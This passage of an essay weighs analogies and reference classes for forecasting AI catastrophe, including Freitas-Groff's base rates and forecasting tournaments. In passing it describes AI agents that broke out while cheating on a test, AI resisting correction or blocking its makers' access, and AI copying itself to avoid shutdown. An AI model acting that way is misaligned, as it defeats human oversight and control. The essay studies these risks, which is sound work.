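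Jets became safe because investigators could study the wreckage, find the cause and have the remaining aircraft modified. The same process could work for any AI failure that leaves people able to investigate and make changes, but the analogy fails Bartha's second condition if nobody is left able to do so.

One weakness of the test is that people can describe a cause as broadly as they like. "Engineers overlooked something" applies to nearly every failure, so it would connect any disaster to any project. To find a useful description, people also have to check it against the successes. Nearly all the Mars missions launched from 2001 to 2020 succeeded, and they also spent months under conditions that engineers could not fully reproduce on Earth. So those conditions don't usually destroy a probe, at least when the team is experienced.

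The test also doesn't produce a failure rate. Hesse had no theory of how much support a good analogy provides, and according to the encyclopedia, many analogies are meant only to show that an idea deserves investigation. The probes and the jets can reasonably be used for that purpose.

### Rules proposed in the AI debate

Barnett's rule for base rates is to search for every relevant case first, whatever image each one brings to mind. This prevents people from choosing only the cases they like within a class, but they can still choose the class. A list of powerful technologies might include asbestos, antibiotics, fire or the printing press, depending on what the person compiling it means by "powerful". Barnett prefers to rely less on analogies and more on detailed arguments about AI.

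One of Barnett's readers proposed trying several classes and several ways of weighting them, to see how much the answer changes. Another proposed that anyone who offers an analogy should also offer a plausible rival, and explain why AI is closer to the first or where it falls between them. This takes more work than offering a single vivid analogy, but it makes people give reasons. The rival should preferably be one that an informed opponent would choose, because a speaker can easily pick a weak one. Even two strong analogies can share a fault. Space probes and jets, for example, are both built from designed parts, so comparing them would not show what changes when nobody designs the parts.

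In 2021 Kokotajlo urged people to stop saying "outside view" and instead name the method they were using. By then, people used the phrase for counting cases in a reference class, extending a trend, drawing a single analogy, averaging several models, deferring to experts and distrusting strange ideas. Research on forecasting supports some of these methods much better than others. LeCun's comparison with turbojets is an analogy, and calling it an outside view would make it seem better supported than it is, because the same term covers Flyvbjerg's tables of finished railways.

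Lovallo told McKinsey that he and Kahneman "really screwed up" when they chose the phrase "outside view", because people think it means the view of an outsider rather than what the two of them meant, which was statistics on past cases.

In *The Outside View's Domain*, an imaginary dialogue, one speaker objects that Kahneman generalised over cases almost as alike as flips of one coin, while his opponent, Plato, is comparing processes that work in entirely different ways. Plato replies that pointing out such differences is taking the inside view, which he considers inferior. By that reasoning, nobody could object to a bad comparison. Forecasters have to look at the details to decide whether the past cases are similar enough, so no forecast can rely on the outside view alone.

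Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses a range of precedents instead of choosing one. In 2023 he drew a graph of how hard it might be to make advanced AI safe, on a scale that runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible. P versus NP, still unsolved at the time, is the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Each person assigns probabilities to points along the scale, such as 30% to the steam engine and 40% to Apollo. Two people who seem to disagree completely may find that their probabilities overlap a good deal.

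Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks the task is at the steam-engine end of the scale, or below it, if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. He does not expect them to fail in that case. A critic answered with the history of steam. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Pumps had never needed brakes, and Cugnot's vehicle had none. He is said to have driven it into a wall. The critic argued that steam power would not have been an easy problem if the first such mistake had killed everybody.

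I think Olah's scale has a serious gap. It measures how much work and insight a problem needs, so a forecaster also has to ask how many attempts people will get. All three of his examples allowed repeated attempts. Other inventors improved on Savery's pump for decades, NASA reached the moon after a fire during a ground test killed the crew of Apollo 1, and a mathematician whose proof fails can try another.

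One reader of the exchange suggested that the two sides also place AI differently because optimists often ask whether people could solve the problem, while pessimists ask whether they will. The default outcome depends on the answer to the second question, which has to account for haste, rivalry and carelessness.

### Four machines compared

A table of features can combine several of these rules. The one below is only an illustration, and its scores are judgments. A score of 0 means the feature causes the makers little trouble, 1 means some, and 2 means a lot. The scores in the two superintelligence columns are inferred from what Yudkowsky and LeCun have said.

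| Feature | Space probe | New type of airliner | Reactor of a proven design | New smartphone | First superintelligence (Yudkowsky) | First superintelligence (LeCun) | Do they agree about AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Lack of access after launch | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Poor understanding of how it works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | In part |
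| Failure that is hard to survive | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | No |
| Ability to work against its makers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | No |

The smartphone could be Samsung's Galaxy Note 7. In September 2016 Samsung recalled about 2.5 million of them because batteries were catching fire. Some of the replacements caught fire too, and Samsung discontinued the model the next month. It used a software update to stop most of the phones from charging, but it depended on owners to send them back. Samsung therefore had less access to its phones than an airline has to its aircraft, but much more than NASA has to a probe.

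Yudkowsky and LeCun could both accept nearly all the scores for the existing machines. Yudkowsky might give reactors a 1 for understanding because of Chernobyl, but this would hardly affect the argument. They also agree that superintelligence will be very new, since LeCun expects it to need a different design from today's language models. Both think nobody yet understands how to make such a system safe, but LeCun expects engineers to work this out as they build it.

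Counting matches would not settle which precedent to use, because each man's scores favor the one he started with. On Yudkowsky's scores, superintelligence matches the space probe on two features and the other machines on none. On LeCun's scores, it matches the airliner on three features and no other machine on more than two.

The causal test is more useful because it identifies which rows matter. Airliners became safe because engineers could get access to them afterwards and because other people were left to learn from each accident. These causes correspond to the rows for access and survival, and the two men disagree about both. Novelty explains little of their disagreement, because they give it the same score.

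The last row affects the scores for access and survival, because an AI that worked against its makers could block their access and try to make its failure permanent. Adding up the scores would therefore count one worry several times, since the three disputed rows are not independent. LeCun's 0 for access depends on an off switch that the AI does not try to disable. He would have to reconsider his scores for access and survival if he raised his score in the last row to 2, and Yudkowsky would have to lower his for both if he became convinced that a superintelligence would never resist correction.

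The OpenAI agents that broke out in July 2026 make a 0 in the last row hard to defend, at least for agents running without their usual safeguards. But they were mostly trying to cheat on a test, and OpenAI could still change its systems afterwards. A fair score for those agents might be 1 for working against their makers and 0 or 1 for access, which doesn't closely match either man's column.

None of the four older machines scores above 0 in the last row, so their records contain no failure rate for a machine that scores 2.

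## Estimates of AI risk built from several reference classes

A forecaster who cannot choose between several kinds of precedent can estimate a rate from each and average the rates. Freitas-Groff did this in 2023 for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070. His starting estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and their averages from about 0.03% to 4%, depending on how he combined them. He meant people to adjust these figures in light of other arguments, and warned that the work was rough.

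That range is wide, but it still counts against some estimates. He concluded that estimates of a few per cent, or a little over ten, fit the historical record. Much higher ones have to rely on a single precedent, the extinction of large animals after humans arrived. He also thought the record justified concern without anyone having to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

### The classes and what they measure

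Five of his six kinds of class give a figure for extinction over fifty years.

| Class | What Freitas-Groff counted | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| New species | Other species that died out after a more capable one arrived | 6.69% | 0 to 67% |
| Threatening inventions | Past inventions that could have looked like a danger to humanity | 3.94% | 0.61% to 6.33% |
| Product defects | Serious faults in cars, drugs and meat, and the US limit for acceptable cancer risk | 2.29% | Almost 0 to 58.5% |
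| AI systems so far | Deaths in recorded incidents, extrapolated to eight billion | 0.07% | 0 to 0.10% |
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war, biological attacks and others | 0.0054% | 0 to 0.056% |

The sixth kind, governments and companies, measures only how much of the world's resources such bodies control.

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to new species, but the extinction rate for that class depends on which species it includes. About 67% of the genera (groups of closely related species) of large animals disappeared soon after humans reached them, which is the rate if humans are the only members of the class. But other great apes are clever too, and he knows of no extinctions that they caused. Averaging over the four genera of great apes gives 17%, and averaging over all 72 genera of primates gives 0.9%. He includes all three figures. To support counting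 the other apes, he quotes Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

Humans seem to have wiped out 62% to 80% of large animal species in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans for longer. Freitas-Groff treats the sudden arrivals as a rough parallel to AI that improves very quickly. The lower extinction rates give people who expect slow progress some reason for hope, though losing a quarter of species would still be alarming.

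The class of known threats gives a very low figure partly because most of them will not occur in any given fifty years. If one does occur, such as a biological attack, the mean chance that it causes extinction is 0.12%, more than 20 times the first figure. The second figure is the better comparison for someone who assumes that companies will build superintelligence. Freitas-Groff expects even that figure to be too low, because an asteroid has no goals and will not pursue survivors.

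It is hard to decide what to count as one system when estimating risk from AI's record so far. Of all AI companies founded since 1982, 0.034% have had an incident that killed or nearly killed many people or caused serious disruption on a national scale. Among major AI companies, the share is 11%.

Freitas-Groff was surprised to find that his reference classes make an AI takeover look much more likely than extinction. His estimates of the share of human resources that AI will control range from 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% to 26%. But he counts arrangements that people are happy with as control. One of his measures for governments is the share of people who are citizens of some country, which is 99.9%. An AI that ran most of the economy at its owners' request would also count, so these percentages are poor estimates of the chance of disaster.

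### Counting threatening inventions

The estimate from past inventions starts with a forecaster who has seen no cases and is as unsure as possible. Statisticians can describe that state with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a spread of belief over every rate from 0 to 100% that averages 50%. In the calculation, it works as though the forecaster had already seen half a catastrophe and half a harmless invention. After *n* real inventions, none of which caused extinction, the average belief about the next one is

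0.5 / (*n* + 1)

The numerator never changes because humanity has never gone extinct, so the estimate depends entirely on *n*. Freitas-Groff's fifty-year figures correspond to values of *n* of about 7, 9 and 81, depending on how he defined a threatening invention.

| Harmless inventions counted | Estimate from his prior | Estimate from a flat prior | Highest rate not ruled out at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
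| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 33% | 99% |
| 9 | 5% | 9% | 40% |
| 81 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 5.5% |

A flat prior, which treats every rate as equally likely at the start, roughly doubles the estimate when there are several inventions. Counting 81 separate inventions instead of 9 categories divides the estimate by eight, even though both counts describe the same history. For example, nuclear weapons count as one harmless case if listed as a category, but as three if the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile are listed separately. The formula treats those three as independent tests of human survival, which they plainly were not.

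The last column uses a different method. It shows the highest true rate that would still leave a 1% chance of no extinctions. With nine safe outcomes, that rate is 40%, so surviving a handful of frightening technologies does not prove that the next one is harmless.

A selection effect could also make these estimates too low. People can only count past inventions if none of them caused extinction, so the count of extinctions would be zero however dangerous the inventions had been. People who study such effects disagree about how far to correct for them. Freitas-Groff instead treats the estimates as upper limits, because they ignore everything else we know, including that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. That long survival is good evidence about the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, but weak evidence about the risk from machines that nobody could build until now.

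### How the weights change the answer

The overall estimate depends on how the classes' rates are combined, because those rates differ widely. For example, the fifty-year mean is 6.69% for new species, 3.94% for threatening inventions and 0.0054% for known threats.

| Method | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.5% |
| 90% on new species, 5% on each of the others | 6.2% |
| 90% on threatening inventions, 5% on each of the others | 3.9% |
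| 90% on known threats, 5% on each of the others | 0.5% |
| Geometric mean (multiply the three and take the cube root) | 0.5% |

Reweighting the reference classes changes the estimate about twelvefold. With equal weights, switching the type of average changes it about sevenfold, an effect that is easy to overlook because the choice of average looks like a technical detail.

An ordinary average suits a forecaster who thinks one of the classes is right but does not know which, as when the invented agency did not know whether its project was a first or a repeat. A geometric mean suits someone who thinks each class roughly measures the same risk, too high or too low by some unknown factor. With an ordinary average, a class with a low rate can do little to offset one with a high rate. If the rate for known threats were a hundred times lower, the equally weighted average would still be 3.5%, but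 the geometric mean would fall from 0.5% to 0.1%.

Reference classes such as the fate of mammoths and the frequency of asteroids are hardly measurements of the same quantity, and there is no reason to think that exactly one of them applies to AI. When Freitas-Groff averaged all his fifty-year extinction estimates, he got 3.75% with one averaging method and 0.03% with the other, a more than hundredfold difference from the same data.

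Despite this, the exercise is useful for testing whether an individual forecaster is consistent. About half the species of large animals died out soon after humans arrived. Someone who estimates the risk from AI at 0.1% by taking a weighted average of reference classes can therefore give that precedent a weight of at most 0.2%, which requires a strong argument that the comparison is irrelevant. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and has no other reason for worry must give it a weight of 40%, which requires a fairly good argument that the comparison is close.

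### The class that is missing

Freitas-Groff's collection contains no class of first attempts at new kinds of engineering, such as space probes, new rockets or prototype reactors. It also omits airliners, so it lacks the precedents that each camp in the main dispute favours.

The closest reference class is product defects, and those products had already been screened. For safety reasons, manufacturers withdrew 1.35% of the new drugs that American regulators approved from 2001 to 2010. But companies abandon about nine in ten of the drugs they begin testing on people, many because they do not work. A rocket on its first flight is more like a drug entering its first trial than an approved drug. Cars on the road and meat in shops are also finished products that their producers have made many times before.

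His low averages therefore are not evidence against Yudkowsky's argument from space probes, because they include no class of that kind. They also don't show that including one would have raised the estimate much. The table adds first attempts as a fourth class to the three above and weights all four equally. It multiplies the failure rates of new rockets given earlier (10% for experienced American builders and 45% for all first flights since 2010) by two guesses at the share of AI failures that would be irretrievable.

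| Failure rate of first attempts | Combined estimate if 10% of failures are irretrievable | Combined estimate if 90% are |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| 45% | 3.8% | 12.8% |

In three of the four cells, the new class hardly changes the average of 3.5%. It has a large effect only if developers of superintelligence resemble newcomers to rocketry and nearly all their failures would be final. Someone who believes both would have little reason to give asteroids equal weight.

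### An attempt to make the two sides agree

Different precedents support different estimates of AI risk, and people have to choose among them. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, has studied how they do so. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to change each other's minds. The participants were 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and 89 experts (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other much.

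Some readers blamed this on a lack of serious engagement, so the institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

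The participants forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, they read, debated online and held video calls with their opponents. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Two months of argument changed the estimates little. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. At the end, the most worried sceptic's estimate (2%) was still below that of the least worried member of the concerned group (2.4%). The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so these medians do not represent the views of forecasters or AI researchers in general.

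Misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Stubbornness is also fairly normal in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said plainly that beliefs had shifted, and another 41% said it was complicated.

Both groups used base rates. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the arrival of humans and the disappearance of large mammals on most continents. Precedents like these make Freitas-Groff's estimates diverge, and each group in effect gave nearly all the weight to its own precedents.

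Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but only one seems to have done so because of precedents, citing a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Three others cited the response of governments and the public to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. These three were reacting to news from outside the project rather than to their opponents' arguments.

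Some sceptics also applied a base rate to the arguments themselves, noting that long chains of reasoning about the future, built on vague ideas such as intelligence, have often turned out wrong. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary defended the concerned group by pointing out that history contains no superintelligence, so anyone who expects one to be dangerous has to argue in several steps, while a sceptic can just point to the past. Another reader rightly answered that this does not make the long arguments any more reliable, and also argued that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign against them.

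### Disagreement about timing

The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human wellbeing.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
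| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The columns do not add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. Over the thousand years, the concerned group estimated a 40% chance of a bad outcome and the sceptics 30%. Several sceptics thought their own forecasts were worryingly high, and one said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The sceptics saw a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks. But when asked when AI would have as much power over humans as humans now have over other species, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics and delays in putting new systems to use. They could therefore accept the comparison with extinct animals and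 still think it irrelevant to this century.

The participants looked for events by 2030 that would narrow their disagreement. The best they found was a report by METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. A typical pair of opponents could expect to close only about 5% of the gap between their estimates by learning whether such a report had appeared. Most of that narrowing would come from finding no such abilities, which would reassure the concerned participants. In one pair, a positive finding would widen the gap, raising the sceptic's estimate from 0.2% to 0.22% and the concerned participant's from 22.9% to 30.5%.

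Other sceptics would respond much more strongly. The median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but that sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would be a good occasion to ask the same 22 people again.

### The forecasters' record on AI progress

The case for deferring to superforecasters depends on their record, which has been poor on AI. In the 2022 tournament, they expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to test results that AI later achieved.

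Forecasters did not do much better once they had seen faster progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

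Experts made the largest error Todd describes. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, found by AI agents.

Todd's explanation for some of his errors bears on the choice of reference class. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the new trend and the old one. Under Kahneman and Tversky's procedure, a forecaster moves the estimate towards the longer record. This usually helps, but here the older years were the wrong reference class.

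Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in a survey was 40% for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecasts were also fairly close on most of the other tests. The clear miss was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where AI beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on economic growth or employment so far, which lends some support to the sceptics' belief that society absorbs new technology slowly.

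These errors were about the speed of AI progress, but the forecast of catastrophe combines the chance that dangerous AI exists by a given date with the chance that such AI causes a catastrophe. The sceptics already put the chance of very capable AI by 2100 at 90%. If they had been certain of it and changed nothing else, their forecast of catastrophe would have risen only from 0.12% to 0.13%. Their forecast was low almost entirely because they thought such AI was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and AI's scores on mathematics tests do not measure that likelihood.

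The speed of AI progress could still matter because the sceptics expected centuries to pass between very capable AI and AI that dominates the world. If that estimate is also far too long, much of the danger they placed after 2100 belongs in this century, and their chance of some bad outcome before 2100 could rise from 7.6% towards the 30% they gave for the full thousand years. That would bring them close to the concerned group's 35%, although the bad outcomes counted include some much milder than extinction. The sceptics' underestimate of the pace of research is only weak evidence that they overestimated this gap, since robots, factories and governments may not speed up along with the models.

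Participants disagreed about whether faster progress would make a catastrophe more or less likely. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 would think a catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely and four would see no difference. Some thought such growth would show that powerful AI was coming, and others thought it would show that people had learned to control it.

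It is no safer to infer that forecasters with a good record can be trusted about 2100. Most of the evidence that some people forecast better than others comes from political questions that resolved within two years. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days. The Forecasting Research Institute expects to learn by 2030 which group was better at predicting near-term AI, but it leaves open how much anyone should then trust that group's forecasts for the end of the century.
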